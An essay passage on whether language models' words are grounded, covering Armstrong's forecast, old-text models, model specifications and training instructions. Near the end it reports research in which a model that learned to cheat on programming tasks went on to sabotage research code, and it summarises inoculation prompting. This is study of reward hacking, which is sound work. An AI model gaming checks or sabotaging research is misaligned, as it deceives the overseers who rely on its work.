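An exchange on Harnad's blog, on the same page as *Doing and Feeling*, gives a small example of a model that accepts images doing better with words. Harnad showed a Claude model a diagram of two joined triangles and asked for an angle. The model overlooked the marks for two equal sides and answered 50°. Harnad then described the figure step by step, and after many corrections the model reached the right answer, 155°. He attributed its difficulty to a lack of visual grounding. But the model had the picture from the beginning, so a model can evidently receive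 an image without seeing what is in it.

It is less clear what the ratings show about meaning. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that there would be little reason to think grounding mattered if the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems did not measurably differ. Xu and colleagues did find differences, but their scales measured how people experience a flower. A model that gets this wrong lacks some knowledge about people, but its word "flower" might still refer to flowers. Xu and colleagues mention that people born blind can represent colours much as sighted people do, and a blind gardener's goal of growing red roses is plainly about red roses.

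A model can also get better at the ratings without acquiring a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on this kind of task. So a high score doesn't prove sensory grounding, and a word may still have meaning even if the model scores low.

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but not use it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts. When the models listed properties freely, they grounded abstract concepts very differently from people, although they could recover the same dimensions when asked about them directly. Two of the models also had internal features related to sensation, internal states and social life. An agent might therefore answer "would this be painful to hold?"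 well but not consider pain when asked to design a handle.

For paperclips, this matters most when the goal depends on what it is like to use one. A model could learn the standard dimensions and the breaking strength of steel wire from text. It might do worse at designing a clip that is easy to slide on with cold fingers, because people seldom describe that movement.

### Armstrong's forecast

If text alone cannot ground a model's words, that might limit what the model can do. In 2020, Armstrong predicted such a limit for the GPT series, OpenAI's line of text models. He thought their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded and that their abilities would plateau at or near the highest human level.

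Armstrong compared two models of the world that a text predictor might learn. One represents humanity and its surroundings in full physical detail. The other is a much simpler model of how people produce text. As long as the simpler model predicts text well, training does not push the system to develop the deeper one, and a system that models human writers should not go far beyond them. Armstrong accepted that other pressures, such as reinforcement learning and people ranking the outputs, could change this, but he thought it unlikely that they would.

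This was wrong as a forecast of where such systems would lead. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, after AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

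*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. Only 78 were counterexamples, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the results did not come mainly from searching case by case for one that broke a conjecture.

The claim that an ungrounded model can be no better than people now looks false, at least for mathematics. But mathematics is where a lack of grounding should matter least. A theorem about groups is true of anything with the structure of a group, whether its members are numbers, rotations or ways of shuffling cards. Putnam's permutations could replace every object that a theorem mentions, and the proof would still hold. If relations can give any words their full meaning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest for "and" and "or", mathematical terms are good candidates.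 So a model might prove the Riemann hypothesis even if its word "paperclip" is ungrounded.

The premise may also no longer apply. Armstrong was writing about systems that learned by predicting human text. Later models have also learned from images and from attempting problems whose answers a program can check. A proof checker rejects a false step even if a famous mathematician would have written it, so a model trained against one gains nothing by imitating human mistakes. Armstrong thought this kind of pressure would be necessary. The mathematical results are compatible with the view that such training links a model's symbols to something outside its text, and also with the view that it makes such a link unnecessary. They do not show what a system trained only to imitate text could have achieved, which was the subject of Armstrong's narrower claim.

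Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Even perfect verification shows only that the formal statement is true. Somebody still has to compare that statement with the question the mathematicians asked. The designer of the paperclip agent has to make the same comparison.

### Models that have read only old books

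Armstrong also proposed training a model on all the physics written up to 1904, perhaps without the papers of Hendrik Lorentz, who had come close to relativity, and testing whether it could produce Einstein's special and general theories. He said he would be extremely surprised, and mildly terrified, if it did, because the model would have to understand in a grounded way what physics was.

Several groups have since built models from old text. *GPT-1905* is the closest to his proposal. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905, which cover Lorentz's theory of the electron and Max Planck's early work but not relativity. In a version of the test quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

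Models of this size are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. GPT-1905 has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that GPT-1900, a sister model of the same size, correctly answered 36.7% of an easy set of school science questions and 23.9% of a harder set, where guessing would get about 25%. Some of the questions may be unfair to a reader from 1900, but a model that cannot answer them will not discover relativity, whether or not its words are grounded.

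A larger model would face the opposite problem, because it might succeed only because text from after its cutoff had leaked into its training data. A scanned book from 1890 can have a modern introduction, and one paragraph about Einstein could spoil the experiment. The 1913 model was checked for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff has presumably read about them. But the test works only if the model is good at recalling events in general, since a model that recalls almost nothing will seem free of leaks even if it isn't.

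*Introducing talkie* describes the largest model so far, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of text written before 1931. The model could not take Armstrong's test, because by 1931 people had been writing about relativity for 25 years. Its developers planned to train a GPT-3-level model next.

Even a clean success might not show what Armstrong thought it would. Einstein derived special relativity from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that the speed of light does not depend on its source. A very good mathematician might find the theory by looking for a consistent way to combine the equations and experimental results in the old papers. After models' mathematical results in 2026, it would be hard to rule out that a model had done the same without gaining a better connection to light or clocks.

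### Written rules in unforeseen cases

A model may know what every word in its instructions refers to and still be unsure how to apply the instructions. Companies that train language models face this problem on a large scale, because they describe how their models should behave in long documents called constitutions or specifications.

They differ in how they handle cases that the documents don't cover. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should rank instructions by who gave them and consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. If two principles of the highest rank conflict, it should default to inaction. This rule is definite, but it may leave a person who needs urgent help worse off.

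Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains its authors' reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Where the text is unclear, the model should choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", considering the authors' explanations and wider intentions. This is close to Petersen's view that an agent should make a vague goal more specific by looking for coherence. Both approaches have the same weakness, because several readings may be equally coherent.

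Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to favour one reasonable value over another, such as profit over fairness, and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 of them. Because they designed the scenarios to force a choice, we can't infer that models disagree about nearly a quarter of ordinary requests.

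Companies may want different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show that any document is unclear either. The comparison among five OpenAI models is more useful because all of them were supposed to follow one published specification. In scenarios where these models disagreed strongly, cases of all five breaking the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. Zhang and colleagues traced some of the problems to conflicting principles, for example when a model should assume that a user has good intentions but also avoid helping with harm.

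Three capable models also judged whether responses complied with the specification, and they agreed with each other only moderately. There is little reason to think that any of them misunderstood words like "harm" or "intention". They could all have known what the words referred to and still differed about what the rules required. Better grounding would not have settled those cases, because the rules left them open.

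Wording can have more influence when it is part of the training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, so the examples did not indicate which feature mattered. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same examples. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model answered in English, in capital letters.

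They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising. The model already tended to answer in Spanish when told to, so training put little pressure on it to change how it behaved in general, whereas nothing in the prompt called for the capitals. This explanation depends on the instruction already meaning something to the model, at least in the sense of affecting what it does. A bare symbol such as G0037 at the top of each example would not have made Spanish any more likely at first, although the model might eventually have learned to connect the two.

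*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a similar effect with a more serious fault. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training then began to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging research code. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The actions that earned reward were much the same in both cases, but the changed instructions made them examples of doing as asked rather than breaking the rules.

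A sentence can therefore sometimes settle what more examples of the same kind would leave open, but only if someone knows what to write. Tan and colleagues could mention Spanish because they had put it in the training data themselves. A designer whose agent has seen only shiny steel paperclips could add "these all happen to be shiny" to the training data, but only after noticing that they were.
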